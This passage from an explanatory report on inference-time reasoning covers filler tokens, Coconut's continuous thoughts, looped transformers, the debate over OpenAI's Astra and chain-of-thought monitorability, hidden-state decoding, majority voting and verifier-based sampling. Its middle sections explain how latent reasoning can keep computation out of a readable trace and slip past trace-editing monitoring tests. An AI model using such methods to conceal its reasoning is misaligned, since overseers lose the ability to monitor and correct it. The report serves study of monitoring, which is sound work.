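| A chain of equations with made-up variable names | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Counting "1 2 3" worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition, so the effect isn't universal. Brauer and colleagues also cite a test by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

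Models can also write the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, did so in 71% of attempts when the researchers showed it examples and told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

### Feeding internal states back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". When a model finishes computing at position t, its last layer holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state h_t. Normally, the software turns this into token probabilities, draws a token and feeds that token back in:

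ordinary next input = e(x_{t+1}), where x_{t+1} ~ softmax(W h_t)

Here W turns the hidden state into token scores, and e turns a token into numbers the model can process. Coconut skips the token:

Coconut's next input = h_t

The model repeats this a fixed number of times, six for the arithmetic problems, and then goes back to writing text. A reader sees only the question and the answer. Unlike dots, this method allows longer chains of dependent steps, because each hidden state passes through every layer before the next one begins.

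A hidden state can also represent several possible next steps at once, whereas writing a token commits the model to one. On one logic puzzle, Hao and colleagues made the model write its next step after a single continuous thought. The model spread its probability over several branches, with 33% on the most likely. After two continuous thoughts, it put 87% on a step from a different branch.

The model needed written reasoning to learn this. Hao and colleagues began with ordinary worked solutions and replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts one at a time, starting from the first. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and tested it on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on logic puzzles that require planning (ProsQA):

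| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training schedule, but no continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but a version trained on the same schedule without continuous thoughts did almost as well, so nearly all of that gain came from the schedule. On GSM8K, the continuous thoughts seem to have added about 12 points. Coconut still scored 9 points below written reasoning there, though it generated only a third as many tokens. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced Coconut on newer models, but the largest has 4 billion parameters and is still much smaller than commercial systems.

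### Looping the same layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Its layers form three groups: a prelude P, a core R and a coda C. To produce one token, the model computes

e = P(x)

s_0 = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

The prelude turns the text x into internal states e. The core then loops r times, updating a second set of states s with the same weights and taking e as input each time. The coda turns the final s into token probabilities p. The prelude and coda have two layers each and the core has four, so r loops give an effective depth of 4r + 4 layers, or 12 layers for two loops and 132 for 32 loops.

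A looped model can still write an ordinary trace, but the text doesn't show how many loops the model ran for each token. With more loops, the model has to write down less of its work. If a calculation needs 1,320 steps that each depend on the one before, and each layer can do at most one step, the model needs at least 110 tokens with two loops but could need only 10 with 32 loops.

The model had 3.5 billion parameters and was trained with a varying number of loops, averaging about 32. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it scored 0% with one loop and 35% with 32. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model had not learned to answer after a single loop. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always used the core once. After the same amount of training text, that version solved 1.8% of the problems and the looped version solved 9.0%, though the looped version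 had used much more computation per token. Easier questions needed fewer loops. On the science questions in SciQ, accuracy was 85% with four loops, 94% with 16, and no higher with 32.

These are promising results for a first attempt, but OLMo 2, a conventional model with twice as many parameters and five times as much training text, scored 62% on GSM8K. The tests let the model use a written trace as well as its loops, so they don't show that looping can replace the trace.

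*LoopCoder-v2* (2026), whose full title recommends looping only once, points out that every loop slows the model and normally increases the memory it needs. But Geiping and colleagues found that their model could reuse the same memory across loops without doing worse on a chat benchmark. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that loops, unlike written traces and Coconut's continuous thoughts, don't lengthen the text a model has to process.

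### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, used in part of the model.

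OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but, as Gizmodo observed, did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reports that he promised at the launch to withhold scaling if OpenAI's ability to monitor its models fell beyond "a certain level", which he didn't define. OpenAI's safety overview acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor but doesn't mention recurrent depth.

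Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal states that people can't read.) After Pachocki's statement, Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI had set the number of loops low but could easily raise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard on monitorability. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, argued that a limit on depth is only useful if it is very low.

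Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was less alarmed. He points out that reusing layers doesn't hide a trace, and that a model with more loops, like a larger model, may simply need to write less. This seems right but incomplete. 64 ordinary layers can do at least as much hidden work as 32 layers run twice, but a developer can't make an ordinary model deeper after training it, whereas Geiping and colleagues' model could use 64 loops despite rarely using that many in training. Greenblatt's question is therefore the important one, and OpenAI's figure isn't enough to answer it.

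The concern also exists inside OpenAI. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that around the start of October the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been warning that the new architecture might make it easier for models to conceal their reasoning. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, are listed first on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, and the researchers dispute its account.

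Several things that would settle the argument have no public figures:

- **The number of loops.** The forum post guesses three or four. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released that model, so outsiders can't convert "within a factor of two" into a number of layers.
- **How far the number could rise.** OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra could use more loops without being retrained, or how much better it would do with them.
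- **How much looping has affected monitorability.** Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, but nobody has published a comparison of Astra with and without loops.

Even doubling a model's depth with loops might matter. The forum post cites experiments on open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without a trace. If loops helped as much as new layers, doubling the depth would make the tasks about six times as long. But the post's author isn't confident in the 1.3 figure and expects loops to help less.

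### Why editing the text can't measure the hidden share

A trace can be accurate in every line and still describe only a small part of the computation. On the large triangle, a model with few loops might have to write out both squares, their sum and the root, while a model with many loops might write only that the third side is about 10,465.65 cm and the perimeter 24,599.65 cm. Both statements are true, and the model may have used the first to get the second, but the trace doesn't show how it found the third side.

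Tests that edit a trace would not detect this loss. If researchers change 10,465.65 to another number and the perimeter changes too, the short trace passes just as the long one would. If they delete the trace and the answer stays the same, they learn that the model can reach the answer without the trace, but not how much of the original computation the trace described. Neither test measures the hidden computation's share of the total, because that computation continues in both cases.

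Results from replacing a trace with dots are also harder to interpret than they were in 2023. If dots can raise a model's accuracy by 30 points, they no longer work as a blank control, because a model that gives the same answer after the replacement may be doing the same computation at the dots.

The hint test can still show that a looped model left out a hint, but not how much else is missing.

### Decoding hidden states into words

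Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can try to read them directly. Brauer and colleagues did this for filler tokens with a tool called the logit lens, which takes a state from partway through the model and applies the step that normally turns the final state into token probabilities. Their method needs no training or labelled examples:

1. Record the hidden state at every layer and every filler token.
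2. Apply the logit lens to the later half of the layers, and subtract the average over all questions to remove tokens that always score highly.
3. Add up the scores across layers and positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Show this list to another language model, the judge, without the question or the answer, and ask what the first model was reasoning about.

For tungsten plus carbon, the method should find 74 and 6. The table shows how often the hidden values were among the top two tokens, and how often they were in the judge's top two guesses when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6:

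| Task | Model | Without judge | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts (both needed) | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two facts (both needed) | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

With shuffled tokens, the success rate was about 1%. The judge's help depends on clues in the list, such as the names of elements. When the researchers removed everything except numbers, its score on two facts fell from 82% to 36% for DeepSeek V3. The judge added almost nothing on the equations, which contain no such clues.

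The decoded values also affect the answers. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored states at 100 dots from one question into the model's run on another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. When the model got the sum of two facts wrong, the lens usually still recovered both facts but not their sum, so the method can locate errors that a reader can't see in the dots.

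The success rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly, on tasks chosen because the hidden value is a single number or name. There is much less evidence for the other two methods. Hao and colleagues say that Coconut's first continuous thought often decodes to an intermediate value, but they illustrate this with one word problem and give no rate. Geiping and colleagues plotted the states of their looped model and saw them move in orbits on numerical questions. This suggests some structure, but a reader can't tell from the orbits what the model is calculating.

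Brauer and colleagues expect a goal or an intent to deceive to be harder to decode than a number, and they didn't test models that were trying to hide anything. Outsiders can't try the method on Astra because it requires access to the hidden states.

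## Sampling many answers and taking a vote

Longer traces and latent reasoning use extra computation on a single answer, while self-consistency uses it to sample many answers and choose the most common one. This helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, taking more samples lowers accuracy.

### How self-consistency works

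Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model writes m traces at a temperature above zero, and the software extracts their final answers, a_1 to a_m. It ignores the rest of each trace and returns the most common answer:

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if sample i gave answer a and 0 otherwise. People usually call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. The software has to be able to tell when two answers match, so the method suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays.

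Wang and colleagues hoped that different correct lines of reasoning would lead to the same answer, while mistakes would lead to a variety of answers. They sampled 40 traces per question and compared the most common answer with the answer from a single trace, generated by always choosing the most probable token. With PaLM 540B, a Google model, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and on AQuA from 35.8% to 48.3%. On ARC-Challenge, where the single trace was right 85.2% of the time, accuracy rose only to 88.7%. The first 5 or 10 traces usually brought most of the gain.

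### When a vote beats a single answer

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are:

P(vote right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability p, a majority vote over five samples is right 68% of the time when p is 60%, but only 32% of the time when p is 40%. With 101 samples, these figures become about 98% and 2%.

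Here p is defined for each question, not for a whole benchmark. If a model has p = 60% on half the questions and p = 40% on the other half, its average accuracy is 50% with or without voting, even though voting changes its accuracy on every question.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right perimeter for the small triangle, 30 cm, in 35% of samples. If the other 65% are spread over 13 wrong answers at 5% each, 100 samples should contain about 35 votes for 30 cm and 5 for each of the others, so 30 cm wins easily. But if 45% of samples leave out the third side and answer 17 cm, 17 cm will usually win, even though the model still gives the right answer in 35% of samples. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that, with three or more options, the outcome depends on how the errors are spread.

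This also explains why the gains level off. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability the model gives it, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most likely answer is right, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling. Further samples can't raise this limit, even if they contain right answers that the earlier ones lacked.

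A large majority doesn't prove that the answer is right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) points out that neither the measure of agreement nor the proof that it converges refers to the correct answer. Small samples also tend to exaggerate agreement. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the winner of a five-sample vote gets 69% of the votes on average.

### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

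*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question 64 times. Voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

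Average accuracy can rise even when voting lowers accuracy on most questions, because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. If the right answer isn't the most common one, the model's accuracy on that question starts below 50% and voting over enough samples takes it to zero, so the loss is at most about 50 points. If the right answer is the most common one, accuracy can start just above 25% with four options and voting takes it towards 100%, so the gain is at most about 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

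The 56.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes any fall in accuracy, even from 2% to zero. A model that is right only a third of the time will also probably favour a wrong answer on most questions, and Llama was barely better than guessing. The result shows that an unchanged average can hide large changes in both directions, but not that voting lowers accuracy on most questions in easier benchmarks.

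The natural remedy is to vote only on questions where voting helps. If Bahuguna had known the best number of samples for each question, accuracy would have reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure accuracy. A practical rule did much worse. It took eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed on it, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8%, almost the same as always voting over 64, although the rule needed only about 40 samples per question.

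The rule failed because agreement was a poor indicator of whether an answer was right. When at least three-quarters of all samples agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Narrow wins are unreliable too. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined votes over five samples from small Qwen and Gemma models. In 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer came from at most two of the five samples. But the same was true of 47–84% of all votes, depending on the model and its level of compression, so a narrow win is weaker evidence of harm than the first figure suggests.

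### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Bahuguna couldn't test reasoning models affordably through commercial APIs. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used open-weight models instead. The main comparison used Qwen3 8B and 32B, which can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the results. Althoubi counted each mode as a separate model and added four models from other families, making eight in all. Each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, giving 74,944 samples.

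To measure how alike a model's errors were, Althoubi used a collision index. For a question with n wrong samples, of which n_a gave the wrong answer a, it is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random, have the same answer. If six wrong answers to the triangle problem are 17, 17, 17, 32, 32 and 34, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.27. If all six are 17, it is 1.

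The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. The last two columns give the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
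| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

On the mathematics benchmarks (the first three), reasoning roughly halved the number of distinct answers. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the answers covered every option with or without reasoning, but with reasoning, more of the errors fell on the same option.

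A model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two modes' errors come from different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine cases that had enough questions. Most of these differences could individually be due to chance, and all came from two sizes of one model, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its magnitude.

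Scattered errors let a right answer win without a majority, so the less scattered errors of reasoning models could make voting less helpful. But reasoning also leaves fewer questions where this matters, because an answer given by most samples wins however the errors are distributed. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning. Both figures include questions with no right samples, which a vote cannot answer correctly. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. Althoubi expected a difference in this direction, but it could be due to chance.

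On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one removed 25% of errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, averaged over four models of each kind. Qwen3 8B rose from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning, which removed 31% of its errors, and from 84.4% to 89.4% without it, which removed 32%. In percentage points, the average gain was 1.1 for reasoning models and 3.5 for non-reasoning models. An earlier version of the paper claimed that voting helped non-reasoning models three times as much, but Althoubi withdrew the claim because the reasoning models had much less room to improve.

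In the same data, reasoning appears to be a better use of tokens than voting, at least for this model on MATH-500. One answer with reasoning took 5,251 tokens on average and was right 94.8% of the time. Eight answers without reasoning took about 9,600 tokens, and voting among them gave the right answer 89.4% of the time.

Althoubi also uses concentrated errors to explain Bahuguna's finding that agreement is a poor guide. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's models weren't reasoning models.

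### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts every sample equally. Confidence-weighted voting gives each sample a weight c_i, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right:

â = argmax_a Σ_i c_i × 1(a_i = a)

Giving right answers more weight in the vote would reduce the number of samples needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than 10 would be enough if right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones.

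Some methods ask the model to rate its own answers, while others use token probabilities. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses token probabilities and can also discard all but the most confident traces before the vote. At each position, it takes the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens. This number is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low log-probabilities. Averaging this number over the trace gives one measure of the trace's confidence.

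Such weights have often made little difference. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's answers by the length-adjusted probability of each trace and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong traces.

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Weighting improved accuracy by an average of 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on the 90 AIME questions.

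These tests could easily have missed small gains because the two votes so rarely differed, and they covered only votes over eight samples. But *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found similar results with 128 traces per question. Weights like those in *Deep Think with Confidence* changed the plain vote's results only marginally, except when the method discarded 90% of the traces. A signal learned from how confidence developed over each trace gave modest but consistent gains.

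Bahuguna's data suggest that confidence helps so little partly because the trace has already settled the answer, so the probability of the final letter mostly reflects the text before it. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model still typically favored its chosen option over the next one by odds of at least 780 million to one. Higher confidence did go with right answers across different questions, but Bahuguna found no such link among samples for the same question, which are the only ones a vote compares.

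The same signal can even count in an answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. A high probability for the answer did this when Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to Qwen3 8B.

### Checking whether an answer comes up again

Prefix consistency gives an answer more weight if the model reaches it again after rewriting the end of its trace, rather than using a confidence score read from the trace. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off the last quarter of each trace and had the model write a new ending. In the strongest version, an answer that appeared both times counted eight times as much as one that appeared once.

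This works because models reproduce right answers more often than wrong ones. With gpt-oss-120b on a set of olympiad-style science questions, the rates were 66% for right answers (r_C) and 22% for wrong ones (r_W). Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model is right with probability p. When the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same weight, so these pairs cancel out. With enough samples, the right answer wins if

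p × r_C > (1 − p) × r_W

If the model is right 40% of the time, about 26 of every 100 pairs repeat the right answer and 13 repeat the wrong one, so the right answer wins a vote it would otherwise have lost. At these rates, it would win whenever the model was right more than about 25% of the time. Real questions are less favourable because they often have more than two possible answers. Iwase and colleagues also found that right answers are repeated less often on harder questions, where they are most likely to lose an ordinary vote.

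Prefix consistency was the best guide to correctness in 15 of the 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks. It reached 99% of the improvement available from plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting needed, and up to 21 times fewer. The largest savings depend on the high 99% target, because plain voting approaches its limit very slowly. In one of the combinations with the largest savings, prefix consistency needed about two-thirds as many tokens as plain voting to reach 75% of the improvement.

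Weighting votes by prefix consistency can also raise the accuracy at which voting levels off. With Ministral 3 14B on AIME 2025, plain voting levelled off at 57.6%, while weighted voting reached 61.6%. But with Nemotron 3 30B on the same questions, plain voting already reached 96.7%, and weighted voting used more tokens to reach that accuracy.

These gains are compatible with Althoubi's null result. Althoubi tested signals drawn from finished answers, not prefix consistency, which generates new text. Iwase and colleagues also found that confidence scores were often little better than chance on harder benchmarks. Together, the studies suggest that generating more evidence about a trace can improve a vote, but that rescoring existing samples rarely does.

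### Stopping early

Early stopping is meant to reach the same result with fewer samples. One method, Adaptive Consistency, stops once the answers so far agree strongly enough. Another draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree.

Iwase and colleagues compared Adaptive Consistency and the batch method with prefix consistency. In the Nemotron case, where prefix consistency did badly, Adaptive Consistency reached 99% of plain voting's improvement with about a fifth of the tokens. On some harder combinations, it stopped too soon to reach 99%. The batch method had trouble when wrong answers were diverse, because the answers within a batch seldom all agreed.

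Bahuguna describes the agreement rule tested on GPQA Diamond as essentially the same idea as Adaptive Consistency. On that benchmark too, the rule saved samples without improving accuracy. If the most common answer is wrong, stopping early can't correct it and may only mean accepting it sooner.

### Overriding the majority

Another approach is to take the vote and then replace the winner if there is good evidence for a different answer. This can rescue a wrong answer or spoil a right one. If R is the number rescued, D the number spoiled and N the number of cases, accuracy changes by

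ΔA = (R − D) / N

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, counted both on 150 competition mathematics questions. Three open reasoning models each voted over 16 responses. The researchers then collected eight more responses and replaced the winner only if enough of these agreed on a different answer. The new responses came from one of three sources:

- **The same model, reasoning again.** This rarely changed anything. When at least seven of the eight had to agree, there were no overrides. The new responses usually confirmed the original answer, and when that answer was wrong, they mostly failed to agree on another.
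- **Programs written by the same model.** The researchers ran the programs and used their outputs as answers. With five of eight in agreement, this rescued 2.81 answers per 100 cases and spoiled 0.67. With six, it rescued 2.59 and spoiled none.
- **A different model.** With five of eight in agreement, more accurate helpers rescued 9.04 answers per 100 cases, and rescues outnumbered spoiled answers at every threshold. Less accurate helpers spoiled more than they rescued when only five or six had to agree.

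The gains from more accurate helpers are less useful than they look. When either of the other models helped the weakest, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the combination was less accurate than a vote over the helper's eight responses alone, despite the extra compute used for the weakest model's 16 responses.

Requiring more programs to agree reduced the number of spoiled answers, partly because it reduced the number of overrides. When all eight programs had to agree, they changed the answer on only eight different questions, which is too few to show how reliable a unanimous override is.

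Before any overrides, the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect choice among the 16 responses would have left more than half of the wrong votes uncorrected.

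## Sampling many answers and selecting one with a checker

Voting usually misses a right answer that appears in only a few samples. A verifier can still find it because it judges each answer separately. How well this works depends on how often the samples include a right answer (coverage) and how well the verifier tells right answers from wrong ones.

### How coverage grows

If each sample is independently right with probability p, all k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

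coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Even a model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has 92% coverage with 50 samples.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the c right ones, and estimate coverage for any k up to n:

estimated coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. With one right answer in ten samples, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate is 50%. Putting c/n = 10% into the first formula would give 41%. This shortcut underestimates coverage on average, because coverage rises steeply when p is small and then flattens, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p lowers it.

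Coverage grows much more slowly on a whole benchmark than on one question, because the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of questions, which a model gets right 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of the time. One sample is right 14% of the time on average. Coverage is 36% with 10 samples, 61% with 100 and 85% with 1,000, because each tenfold increase adds roughly one more group to the questions answered correctly at least once. If the model had a 14% chance on every question instead, coverage would be 78% with 10 samples.

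*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) found this kind of steady growth with up to 10,000 samples per question. Each tenfold increase in samples often raised coverage by a similar amount. Newer models show the same slow growth. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28.5% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench with one sample, 55.2% with eight and 78.5% with 256. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved 93% with eight samples.

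Coverage also includes lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of the tiny Pythia-160M on MATH from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many of those correct answers were probably guesses, since only the final answer had to match.

### Three kinds of verifier

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, y_1 to y_N, and returns the one with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax_i s(q, y_i)

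where s(q, y_i) is the verifier's score for answer y_i to question q. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the software can stop at the first answer it accepts.

Some verifiers check answers by running a program. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Each test gives a definite result, but the tests can't cover every input.

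An outcome reward model is a neural network trained on finished solutions, each labelled by whether its final answer was right, to estimate the probability that a new solution is right. The labels are easy to produce because a program can compare answers, but a solution with flawed reasoning is still labelled right if it reaches the right answer. On the small triangle, this would include a trace that calculates the third side as 16, then uses 13 and answers 30.

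A process reward model scores each step, so it could give the 16 a low score. Its training labels come from people who mark the steps, or from sampling many continuations of a partial solution and counting how many reach the right answer. The software then combines the step scores into one, often by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Multiplying favours short solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a 20-step solution gets 0.67 and a 10-step solution gets 0.82.

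### Turning coverage into accuracy

In SWE-bench Lite, models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and unit tests check whether each fix works. Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems and cost less than one attempt per problem with GPT-4o using the same software tools (29.6% for about $11 in total, compared with 24% for $39).

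The 56% probably overstates what a developer would have gained, because the same tests selected and graded the fixes. A faulty fix that passed the tests counted as a success, and developers often don't have tests for a bug before they fix it. The tests were also unreliable on 11.3% of the problems, although leaving out those problems gave similar results.

Formal proofs avoid most of this problem, because the checker rejects invalid ones. When Brown and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write many proofs for each problem in the formal language Lean, it solved more problems than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did with one attempt at each.

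### The ceiling set by false positives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

P(right | accepted) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose that 5% of samples are right (p = 5%) and that the verifier accepts every right answer (t = 100%) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%). Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts all 50 right answers and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 51% of accepted answers are right. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one, but each accepted answer still has a 51% chance of being right. When f is zero, rejecting right answers only increases the number of samples needed. Otherwise, it also lowers the share of accepted answers that are right.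 If this verifier rejected half of the right answers, that share would fall to 34%.

The ceiling applies to a single accepted answer. A vote among many accepted answers could do better here, because the correct answer would have just over half the votes. Voting suits numerical answers better than programs, since two correct programs are rarely identical.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false positives on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then graded the accepted programs with much larger sets of hidden tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

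Weaker models produced false positives more often, so a weak model's accepted programs could be right less often than a strong model's first attempt. In that case, the weak model cannot catch up by sampling more. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

They also estimated how many attempts are worth making when a wrong answer does harm. A right program earned 1 point, a false positive cost c points, and finding no passing program scored 0. Returning an accepted program that is right with probability r is worthwhile on average only if

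r − c(1 − r) > 0, or r > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, accepted programs must be right more than 80% of the time. At this value of c, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. More attempts didn't help because models solve the easy tasks within the first few, and later attempts go to harder tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

These curves turn down because of the penalty. With c = 0, extra attempts never reduce the number of tasks solved under this rule, because the software keeps sampling only while it has no answer to return. The low limits also don't apply to every model. False positives increased much more gradually for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B, so the best number of attempts was higher when the penalty was low.

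### Selecting with reward models

With best-of-N, accuracy can fall as N grows, not just level off, because the method picks the highest-scoring answer rather than the first acceptable one. A larger N gives the model more chances to produce a wrong answer that the reward model scores far too highly.

Suppose 30% of answers are right and get a score of 0.9, 69% are wrong and get 0.3, and the remaining 1% are wrong but get 0.99. Best-of-N succeeds if the samples include a right answer and none of the overrated ones:

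accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

The selected answer is correct 30% of the time with one sample and 88% with ten, but only 37% with 100. With 500 samples, it is correct less than 1% of the time, although coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) is practically 100%. A reward model that works well on ten samples can therefore fail on 500, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

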